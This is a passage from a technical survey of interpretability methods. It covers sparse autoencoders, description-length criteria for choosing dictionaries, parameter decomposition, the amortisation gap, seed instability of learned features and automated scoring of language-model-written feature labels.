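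They also used entropy to study the language model itself. In Llama-3.2-1B, the entropy of a layer's activations rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, and deeper layers level off later. This suggests that each layer can carry a limited amount of information about the context. But each layer and position has its own autoencoder with its own error, so some of the differences in entropy may come from differences in fidelity. Very short codes can also lose a lot of information. When they stored only the latents that departed from their usual state, the activations shrank to about 1% of their original size, but the cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals was only 0.68 to 0.82.

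### Binary latents without an entropy penalty

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made latents binary for a different reason. Many latents, like the one for Arabic script, have a clear meaning only when they fire strongly, and an SAE might encode uninterpretable information in the exact strength. Their method applies TopK and then sets every remaining value to 1. Training minimises squared error, with a straight-through estimator for the step function, and the loss does not include a bit count.

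The experiments mainly used transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs but predict a sublayer's output from its input. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, binary transcoders raised the model's loss more than ordinary ones did. Labels written by a language model predicted the average binary latent at least as well as the average ordinary one, but when latents were weighted by how often they fired, the ordinary transcoders did slightly better. The binary transcoders had a few latents that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent of these fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%.

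Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these latents, and they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes". Some of their other results are more favourable. In three of four layers, probes restricted to a few latents detected known concepts better when those latents were binary. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary latents had better label scores even when the scores were weighted by frequency, although this result comes from a single training run.

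An entropy penalty might have discouraged the very frequent latents. An on/off latent that fires on half of all tokens has an entropy of 1 bit per token, about 90 times that of one that fires on one token in 1,000. TopK treats the two alike, because each takes up one of the k places whenever it fires. The binary autoencoder with the entropy penalty had no such group of frequent latents in layer 11 of Llama-3.2-1B, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the penalty alone.

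Comparing transcoders at the same k also puts the binary versions at a disadvantage. In the GPT-2 example from the previous section, each active latent takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 to record its value. Binary latents don't need the 7 value bits, so 47 of them take about as many bits as 32 ordinary ones. A comparison at equal bits would allow the binary transcoder about 48% more active latents, which would reduce its loss by some amount.

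### Decomposing the weights

A short description of a network's activations doesn't explain how the network computes them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same principle to the network's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights θ as a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism:

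θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Every component is as long as θ and can include weights from several layers. APD trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss makes a few components sufficient for each input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the k most important ones, and penalises any difference between the output of this reduced network and the original. In some experiments it also compares hidden activations, to stop the components from reaching the same output by another route.
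- The simplicity loss favours components that involve few layers and few directions within each layer. It approximates the total rank of the matrices in the active components. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction, so it takes only m + n numbers to describe instead of m × n.

The colour example from the first section shows which decompositions these losses favour. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the arrows for red, green and blue, and let the network compute ReLU(WᵀWx), where x lists the amounts of each colour. W can be split into three components, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, each has rank one, and the green component alone gives the right output for a green input. Splitting W into its two rows, one for each neuron, also gives rank-one parts that add up to W. But the right output for a green input then requires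 both parts, so the minimality loss is lower for the columns.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. The first was Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, where each APD component came to represent one feature. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. APD found the known mechanisms in all three, with small errors, but each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on settings such as k.

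*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces SPD, a successor to APD that needs less compute. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, called subcomponents, so they are simple from the start. A trained function predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the network to still give its original output. A lower g therefore allows more of the subcomponent to be removed, up to all of it when g is 0. A penalty pushes g towards zero, so it should be high only for subcomponents that the network needs. This removes the need to choose k. The paper reports better recovery of known mechanisms than APD, on slightly larger networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapts SPD to text by predicting g separately at each position. In "Sat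 by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows.

The largest network decomposed this way is still a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decompose it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. During training, their version, VPD, searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage, which random removal might never find, and makes the decomposition withstand them. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieve, with similar interpretability and less feature splitting. Less splitting is to be expected, because two copies of a mechanism for different contexts, each sufficient on its own, would add up to twice the original weights.

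These losses all penalise the number, frequency or rank of the components in use as a proxy for the number of bits, much as L0 is a proxy for description length in an SAE. Bushnaq and colleagues do use description length to group subcomponents into larger components, but they rarely needed the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually. Mechanisms that the network uses on almost every input are a harder case, because there are few inputs on which to observe the network without them. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter argues that the method should in theory separate two very frequently used circuits, but doubts that it can in practice yet.

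### How the bit count depends on its settings

Description length depends on several choices that can change how SAEs rank, even though its obvious unit makes it look more objective than a sparsity penalty.

Which of two SAEs has the shorter description can depend on the precision chosen for the latents' values. Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 40 and a million latents, and another has an L0 of 50 and 16,384 latents. The simple formula is L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits per value and D is the number of latents. With 7 bits per value, it gives 1,077 bits for the wide SAE and 1,050 for the narrow one. With 16 bits per value, it gives 1,437 and 1,500, so the wide SAE now has the shorter description. The MDL-SAE procedure reduces this problem by setting the precision according to its effect on the error, but someone still has to decide how large an effect is acceptable.

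The choice of code also affects the description length. For on/off latents, the bit count from Anthropic's combined histogram depends only on the number of latents and how often they fire on average, while separate entropies also depend on how unevenly they fire. Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 therefore get the same bit count from the combined histogram but can get different ones from separate entropies. In image processing, Ramírez and Sapiro report that earlier researchers used a sophisticated form of MDL but based their codes on Gaussian distributions, which fit the data badly, and the resulting denoisers performed very poorly.

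The tolerance can even determine which concepts get a latent. Suppose dogs appear on 10% of tokens and come in four equally common breeds. Each dog's activation is a shared "dog" direction of length 1 plus a perpendicular direction of length 0.3 for its breed, and the breed directions are at right angles to one another. There are three obvious ways to represent them with on/off latents:

| Latents | Squared error on dog tokens | Bits per token |
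|---|---|---|
| one for all dogs | 0.0675 | 0.469 |
| one for each breed | 0 | 0.675 |
| one for all dogs and one for each breed | 0 | 1.144 |

The shortest description has a latent for dogs in general when the tolerance is loose, but four latents for breeds and none for dogs in general when it is strict. Nothing in the activations shows which tolerance is right, and one tolerance seems unlikely to suit every concept. Researchers could instead report the shortest description at several tolerances, but that requires even more SAEs.

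Selection already takes a lot of compute, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The SAEs being compared must all have about the same error, so researchers first have to find the L0 that produces that error at each width. With eight widths and four attempts at each, one layer takes 32 training runs. These runs take little compute for handwritten digits, but a lot for every layer of a large language model.

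### Codes that the encoder misses

The measured description length also depends on the encoder, which only approximates the best code that its dictionary allows. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the resulting loss of quality the amortisation gap. Amortisation here means learning one function for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to find an optimal code for every activation.

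O'Neill and colleagues consider activations that combine up to K features from a larger set, where K is at least two and a search could recover the features exactly. They prove that the standard encoder, a single layer of weights followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU, cannot recover all of them, even with a perfect dictionary.

The colour example shows why. In the first section, the simple encoder lost a faint green mixed with full red. Better weights could fix that mixture but not every mixture. If an activation (x₁, x₂) combines at most two colours, the correct amount of red is

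ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

For full red with 0.4 green, the activation is (0.8, 0.346), and the formula correctly gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. But a latent that takes the ReLU of one weighted sum can't compute this formula, because the slope of |x₂| changes at zero and the latent's slope is constant wherever it is active. An encoder with a hidden layer can compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) and get every such mixture right.

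The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is in practice. On synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that an iterative search recovered the true codes more than 10% better than an SAE did, by a measure based on correlation. The gap between a standard encoder and one with a hidden layer grew in a larger test with 1,000 features. The gap may be smaller on real activations. When Engels and colleagues replaced an SAE's encoder with a slower search, unexplained variance fell by only 3–5%.

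O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 latents. An ordinary SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.061 at an L0 of 35.7. An SAE whose encoder had one hidden layer reached 0.055 at an L0 of 31.1. At 7 bits per value, it needs about 655 bits per token, compared with 750 for the ordinary SAE. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so the better encoder may have helped by producing a better dictionary as well as by finding shorter codes. An iterative search used fewer active latents but had a higher error than both, at 0.070. The team thinks they did not tune it well.

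Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple to avoid finding features that the network cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because many nonlinear steps produce a layer's activations. In their experiment, labels predicted the latents of the more complex encoder better, with a median F1 score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6. But they wrote the labels from each latent's ten strongest activations, which tend to be the clearest, and they say the difference needs further investigation. A high label score also doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Description length can't be used to decide how complex the encoder should be, because it doesn't count the encoder.

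The gap can distort a comparison between SAEs, because a good dictionary may have a long measured description only because its encoder uses it badly. Selection needs just one number per SAE, so researchers could compare the dictionaries more fairly by running a slow search on a sample of tokens and counting the bits in the codes it finds. But anyone who then used the winning SAE with its ordinary encoder would see different latents fire from the ones used to score it.

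## Whether the shortest faithful code is readable and unique

Choosing SAEs by description length would rest on two assumptions even if researchers could always find the shortest code that a dictionary allows. The first is that people find short codes easier to understand. The second is that no very different dictionary does almost as well as the best one.

### Short proofs and understanding

The best argument that short codes are readable is that understanding something lets a person describe it more briefly. Someone who knows that a network adds two numbers can predict its output for a million pairs without listing them. So a short description that still predicts the network accurately must have captured some regularity in it.

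Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea with mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and worked out how the models do it. A model attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The team then wrote 102 procedures that each prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the arithmetic operations it needs, and how little understanding of the model it uses by "unexplained dimensions", the number of free values still needed to describe the model given the proof's assumptions about its structure.

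| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Use the structure of attention | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also use what attention depends on | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The first proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Because attention takes a weighted average, the second only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The third also uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, so it can treat many smaller numbers together by assuming the worst case for them.

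Proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and the team could not shorten the parts about components they did not understand. Some short proofs replaced the attention pattern with a simple approximation, and these proved higher accuracy for models whose actual pattern was closer to the approximation. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

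However, this supports the link in only one direction, from understanding to shortness. The researchers understood the models first and then found shorter proofs. An optimiser would have to start from shortness, and it might exploit regularities that nobody can put into words. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The short proofs also lost a lot of accuracy. A model contains many small errors with no apparent structure, and a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. If so, some of a network's behaviour has no description that is both short and faithful.

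### The price of unmixed latents

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue that efficient codes tend to mix concepts. They measure a code's rate (in information theory, the bits needed to send it) by L0, and its distortion (the error that remains) by mean squared error. Because they don't count the bits needed for the code or the decoder, their results apply directly to sparsity and only indirectly to description length.

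They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which requires knowing the true concepts:

P = average over latents i of (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ))

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and vⱼ is the direction of concept j. A latent that points along one concept contributes 0. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

The paper's main theorem states that a stricter limit on P can never lower the L0 needed for a given error, or the error possible at a given L0. This is because a stricter limit leaves only a subset of the SAEs to choose from, and the best of a subset cannot beat the best of the full set. The same reasoning would work for a limit on any other property. The theorem also allows the increase in L0 or error to be zero, so the paper's claim that reducing polysemanticity is "never a free lunch" goes further than the theorem.

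To show when the cost is real, Mencattini and colleagues use a simplified model. Concepts are either present or absent, their directions are at right angles, the SAE has no offsets, and each latent adds up whole concepts. If every latent represents one concept and fires only when it is present, then

L0 + squared error = average number of concepts present

because each active latent removes exactly one unit of error. A mixed latent can do better. Suppose two concepts always occur together, on 10% of tokens. Two separate latents have an L0 of 0.2 and no error, but one latent for the pair has an L0 of 0.1 and no error.

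Mixing two concepts in one latent can lower the error even if they don't always occur together. Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts, A, B and C, and both latents can fire at once. If the latents represent B and C, the SAE always misses A. Replacing the B latent with one that fires when A and B are both present lowers the error if more than half of the tokens with B also have A.

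Mencattini and colleagues conclude that how often concepts occur together matters, not whether they are correlated. For example, three independent concepts each present on 60% of tokens meet the condition. This seems to contradict the experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which latents did not mix uncorrelated features. The difference is probably due to the missing offset in Mencattini and colleagues' setup. A standard decoder's fixed offset can supply the average amount of concept A on every token. The best amount of A to add to the latent for concept B is then the share of tokens with B that have A minus the share of tokens without B that have A, which is zero if the two concepts are independent. For ordinary SAEs, correlation is therefore probably the better guide to whether latents will mix concepts.

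The team also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying k and the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. SAEs with less polysemanticity had a higher error or a higher L0. Twenty directions in six dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so the trade-off does not depend on assuming that they are. A similar trade-off appears in a real model, where Matryoshka SAEs have far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs but explain slightly less variance.

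The last experiment is less convincing. Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs from SAEBench in which one had a lower L0 or a lower error than the other, and was no higher on either. They expected that SAE to be more polysemantic, and counted a violation whenever an interpretability measure favoured it. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, the violation rate was 89% for scores based on labels from a language model and 35% for probes restricted to a few latents, compared with 50% for guessing. They infer that label scores are a poor measure of polysemanticity. But the theorem concerns only the best possible SAE at each L0 and error, so a trained SAE can be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than a worse one without violating the theorem.

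Counting bits instead of active latents does not remove the incentive to mix concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, consider a network that represents objects with one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If all combinations are equally common, the bits compare as follows:

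| Latents | L0 | Bits with a separate code for each latent | Bits with one joint code |
|---|---|---|---|
| six (three colours, three shapes) | 2 | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| nine (every combination) | 1 | 4.53 | 3.17 |

When each latent is coded separately, using latents for the nine combinations takes about one bit less than using separate colour and shape latents, even though colour and shape are independent. In the earlier example of two independent yes/no features, giving each feature its own latent took fewer bits. Here, coding each latent separately wastes bits because it ignores the dependence among the three colour latents, which arises because an object has only one colour.

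A mixed latent can be easy to read. "Blue square" contributes 0.5 to P, but its label is clear. However, a reader who wants to find everything blue needs three latents instead of one.

### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they paired the latents of one with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

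Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarity threshold of 0.7 for counting latents as shared is somewhat arbitrary, but most pairs were either very similar or clearly different, so a slightly different threshold probably wouldn't change these percentages much.

One possible explanation is that the network has a huge number of features and each SAE finds a random sample of them. Results from more seeds are evidence against the simplest version of this, in which every latent has the same independent chance of appearing in each SAE. Across nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If each latent had a 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would have no match. Some latents seem to recur reliably, while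 others depend on the run.

Some latents found in only one run are interpretable. Labels predicted shared latents better on average, but they also predicted many unshared ones well. For example, one latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on unrelated text. A single SAE therefore misses some features that people could understand.

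The amount of overlap depends on the SAE. It fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionary or let more latents fire, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of narrower ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in both runs. So the 30% figure doesn't apply to all SAEs, but the trend with width makes it seem less likely that larger dictionaries will converge on one set of features.

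Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the training loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Two SAEs might therefore be imperfect approximations of the same ideal dictionary. The benefit of longer training fits this explanation, but the differences between widths fit less easily.

### Changing the width

To find out what a wider dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different widths, eight of them trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and two on Gemma-2-2B. In the GPT-2 SAEs, adding a latent from a wider SAE to a narrower one usually lowered the narrower SAE's error if the latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction already there. Such latents carry information that the narrower SAE missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were of this kind when compared with an SAE of 768 latents, including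 one for the phrase "make sure". Latents with a higher similarity mostly repeated what the narrower SAE already captured, so adding them helped only if the team removed their counterparts.

Narrow dictionaries are incomplete, and the latents in wide ones can often be divided further. Leask and colleagues divided them with a "meta-SAE", which treats each decoder direction of a wide SAE as an activation to decompose. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

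The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of each direction was not a combination of these parts. The overlap between the directions for Einstein and for scientists also doesn't show that the network treats Einstein as merely a combination of more general concepts. The evidence that narrow SAEs are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that wide SAEs contain compounds. Still, Leask and colleagues found no width that gave canonical units, their term for a unique and complete list of indivisible features.

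### When the true features are recoverable

A network might have a unique set of true features even if current SAEs don't find it. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. The main one, the spark condition, is that no two different codes with at most k active latents produce the same activation. If two dictionaries of the same width both satisfy this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations with k active latents, they are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. A dictionary can therefore be unique even if it has more directions than the activations have dimensions.

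The theorem's definition of "sufficiently varied" is demanding. It uses k × C(D, k)² suitable activations, where D is the dictionary's width, k is the number of active latents, and C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from D. That is 940,800 activations for 16 latents with three active, and more than 10³⁹⁰ for 25,000 latents with 65 active, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. Fewer may be enough in practice, but real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly.

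Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs towards the spark condition because the encoder learns to recover each code from the activation it produces. But an ordinary encoder cannot recover every code exactly if the dictionary has more latents than dimensions and at least two latents can fire together, which is the limitation behind the amortisation gap. The theorem therefore shows that a unique dictionary can exist, but not that training will find it.

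In a small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, TopK SAEs came close to recovering the true feature directions. The data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The conditions were favourable because they had set both the width and k to the correct values.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It shows that an SAE's latents can have the wrong values even when its directions are right, because of the same interference as in the colour example. This interference disappears only when features are so sparse that two almost never occur together.

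Cui and colleagues also state that, in this extremely sparse case, the true directions are the only solution for an SAE with as many latents as there are features. This isn't always true for ReLU SAEs, because their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty. Suppose four features point right, left, up and down in a plane. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it needs two active latents for each feature instead of one. Sparse data alone therefore doesn't determine the dictionary. Preferring short codes selects the right one here, which is a point in favour of compression.

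### Two codes for one activation

Even when the dictionary is fixed, an activation can have several equally good codes. Suppose latents 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and latent 3 has the direction (f₂ − f₁)/√2. The activation f₁ + f₂ then has two codes:

- Latents 1 and 2 both fire with a value of 1.
- Latent 1 fires with a value of 2 and latent 3 with a value of √2, because 2f₁ + (f₂ − f₁) = f₁ + f₂.

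Both codes have an L0 of 2 and no error. People cannot add and subtract the meanings of labels as exactly as vectors, so someone who reads the labels of latents 1 and 2 will get a different explanation from someone who reads those of latents 1 and 3. The encoder returns only one code, but another encoder for the same decoder might return the other. The incoherence argument against standard SAEs is that fidelity and L0 do not determine the explanation of an activation. The first code has a lower L1 penalty, because its values add up to 2 instead of 3.41, but there is no obvious reason to choose codes by the sum of their values rather than, for example, the sum of their squares.

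Proponents of MDL-SAEs suggest choosing the code with the shorter description. If latent 1 usually fires near 1 and rarely at 2, the first code takes fewer bits. Ties in L0 are common because L0 is a whole number for any one activation, but two codes seldom take exactly the same number of bits.

Two faithful codes can have nearly the same length. Suppose latent 1 has a value of 1 on 1% of tokens and a value of 2 on 0.5%, while latent 2 fires on 0.1% of tokens and latent 3 on 0.2%, each with only one value. A code that uses latent 1 at value 1 and latent 2 takes about 16.6 bits, and so does a code that uses latent 1 at value 2 and latent 3. If latent 3 fired on 0.25% of tokens instead, the second code would be about 0.3 bits shorter. That difference corresponds to odds of about 1.25 to 1, which is a weak reason to show a reader one explanation and hide the other.

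These frequencies also depend on earlier choices between the codes. Using latent 3 more often reduces the bits needed to encode it, so it becomes the better choice next time. Two people could start with the same dictionary, settle on different codes, and each find that their own choice gives the shorter description.

When two whole dictionaries differ by only 0.001 bits per token, the difference reflects the coding settings more than the network, even though it adds up to a million bits over a billion tokens, which would usually be overwhelming evidence under MDL. Changing the precision of the latents' values can shift the total by hundreds of bits per token, and the tolerance and the type of code matter too. Description length can rule out clearly wasteful dictionaries, but when the gap is smaller than the effect of the settings, it would be safer to keep all the close candidates and rely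 on the latents they share.

### Consistency and usefulness

Song and colleagues suggest treating consistency between training runs as a goal in its own right. They pair up the latents of two SAEs and average the absolute cosine similarity of the paired directions, which gives 1 if the dictionaries match perfectly. If latents recur across runs, researchers can reuse labels instead of labeling every new SAE from scratch, and a latent is less likely to be an accident of one run. In the synthetic test, consistency between runs closely tracked how well the SAEs had recovered the true features.

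Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 on a language model's activations, and SAEs with more similar directions also had more similar labels. This average isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which is the share of latents above a similarity threshold. For example, if 60% of latents had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but 40% would fall below the threshold. Song and colleagues favour TopK over ReLU for consistency, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable.

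Consistency cannot replace the other criteria. An SAE that copies each neuron into its own latents gives the same dictionary every time, and so would an optimiser that always found the same mixed latents. Consistency seems more useful for choosing between dictionaries that are about equally short and faithful.

Others give up on finding a single correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and to report how stable they are across seeds. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. Several dictionaries could pass such tests, but even meaningful features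 can fail them. In models trained on artificial languages, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found some that did not have the intended effects when researchers changed them.

This view suits someone who needs a detector for a particular concept, because any dictionary that contains a good detector will do. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features and confirm that none is dangerous. If two equally good SAEs can share only 30% of their latents, not finding a deception latent in one of them is weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

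## Labelling features with language models instead of people

Choosing a dictionary by its fidelity and description length doesn't reveal what its latents represent. A person checking a model for deception, for example, has tens of thousands of latents and no way to tell which ones relate to deception. Each latent needs a label, and someone has to check that the label is right.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write a label for what makes a neuron fire, then predict the neuron's activity from the label alone. They scored each label by how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity. OpenAI released the labels, which it called imperfect, and their scores for every neuron in GPT-2. Researchers now use the same approach to name SAE latents and compare dictionaries.

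Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAEs. They run the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires. For each latent, the language model Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a short label. One example is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A tight end is a player who both blocks and catches passes. This latent can illustrate all the main ways of scoring a label.

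### Simulation

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token. Cui and colleagues describe a typical procedure:

1. Take a 64-token passage from each of 50,000 lines of web text, and record the latent's value on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 passages with the strongest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a label.
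3. Give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other passages, without the latent's values. Five are strongly activating, and the other five are random passages on which the latent's value varies. GPT-3.5 predicts the value for every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

If a is the actual value on a token and p is the predicted value, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

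where ā and p̄ are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the passages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the latent scores about 0.

The sentence in the table is from Paulo and colleagues, but the values for the tight-end latent are invented. The last two rows show what a model might predict from a good label and from one that is too broad.

| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | had | his | boss |
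|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "tight end" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "American football" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good label scores 0.96 and the broad one scores 0.43. Only the pattern matters, so halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged.

Simulation often penalizes broad labels less than this does. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' method, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" covers every case in which the latent fires, but also many in which it doesn't. A test made up mostly of passages that activate the latent will contain few of the cases in which "stop" appears and the latent doesn't fire.

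### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead treat a label as a yes/no test of whether a latent fires. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so they consider it more important to predict whether it fires than how strongly.

In detection, a language model reads the label and five unmarked passages and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. For the tight-end latent, it should answer 1 for the sentence about Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. It doesn't have to identify which word activates the latent.

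Fuzzing marks some words in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked words fit the label. The model should accept the Gronkowski sentence if "tight end" is marked. It should reject a sentence about offensive line coaches if only "about" is marked, even though the sentence is about football.

Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 that don't. The score can be the share of correct answers, which is how *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a study of whether easily labelled latents are also good for steering a model, defines the SAEBench label score. When the two groups differ in size, researchers often use balanced accuracy:

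balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

A model that always answers yes gets 0.5, whatever the mixture of passages.

The scoring methods reveal different mistakes. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection, because it described the right words but not the passages in which they activate the latent. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation, because recognising a marked web address is much easier than predicting which part of it activates the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

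Their cost estimates, for 100 passages per latent at 2024 prices, come to the following amounts per latent:

| Method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Fuzzing | 0.7 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 3.6 cents | 32 cents |
| Simulation, token by token | 19 cents | $2.19 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of leading closed models don't reveal. Writing the labels costs little by comparison. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 for a million latents, although at the prices in the table it would cost at least $400.

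At these rates, detection with Llama would cost about $94,000 for the 16 million latents in the GPT-4 dictionary. Human ratings would be unaffordable at that scale, so label scores are a practical substitute if they agree with what people would say.

To test this, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to accurate. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A fourth score, which takes even less compute and compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, reached only 0.32. The first three scores can separate good labels from bad ones on average, but they will often be wrong about an individual latent.

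### Scoring a latent without a label

All these scores depend on the label as well as the latent, so a clear latent can score badly if a model labels it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) evaluate latents without labels in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They count a latent as interpretable if people can tell which passages activate it, even if nobody can describe the pattern in a few words.

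Their main test is intruder detection. A person or a language model reads five passages, four of which activate the latent, and tries to pick out the intruder that doesn't. For the tight-end latent, four passages might have "tight end" marked, while the intruder has random words marked and comes from passages that activate other latents. The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

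Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2-135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the latent most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

They also tried a much cheaper test, example-embedding scoring. A small model turns each passage into a vector that represents its content. For a new passage q that activates the latent, they calculate

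Δ = average similarity of q to other activating passages − average similarity of q to non-activating passages

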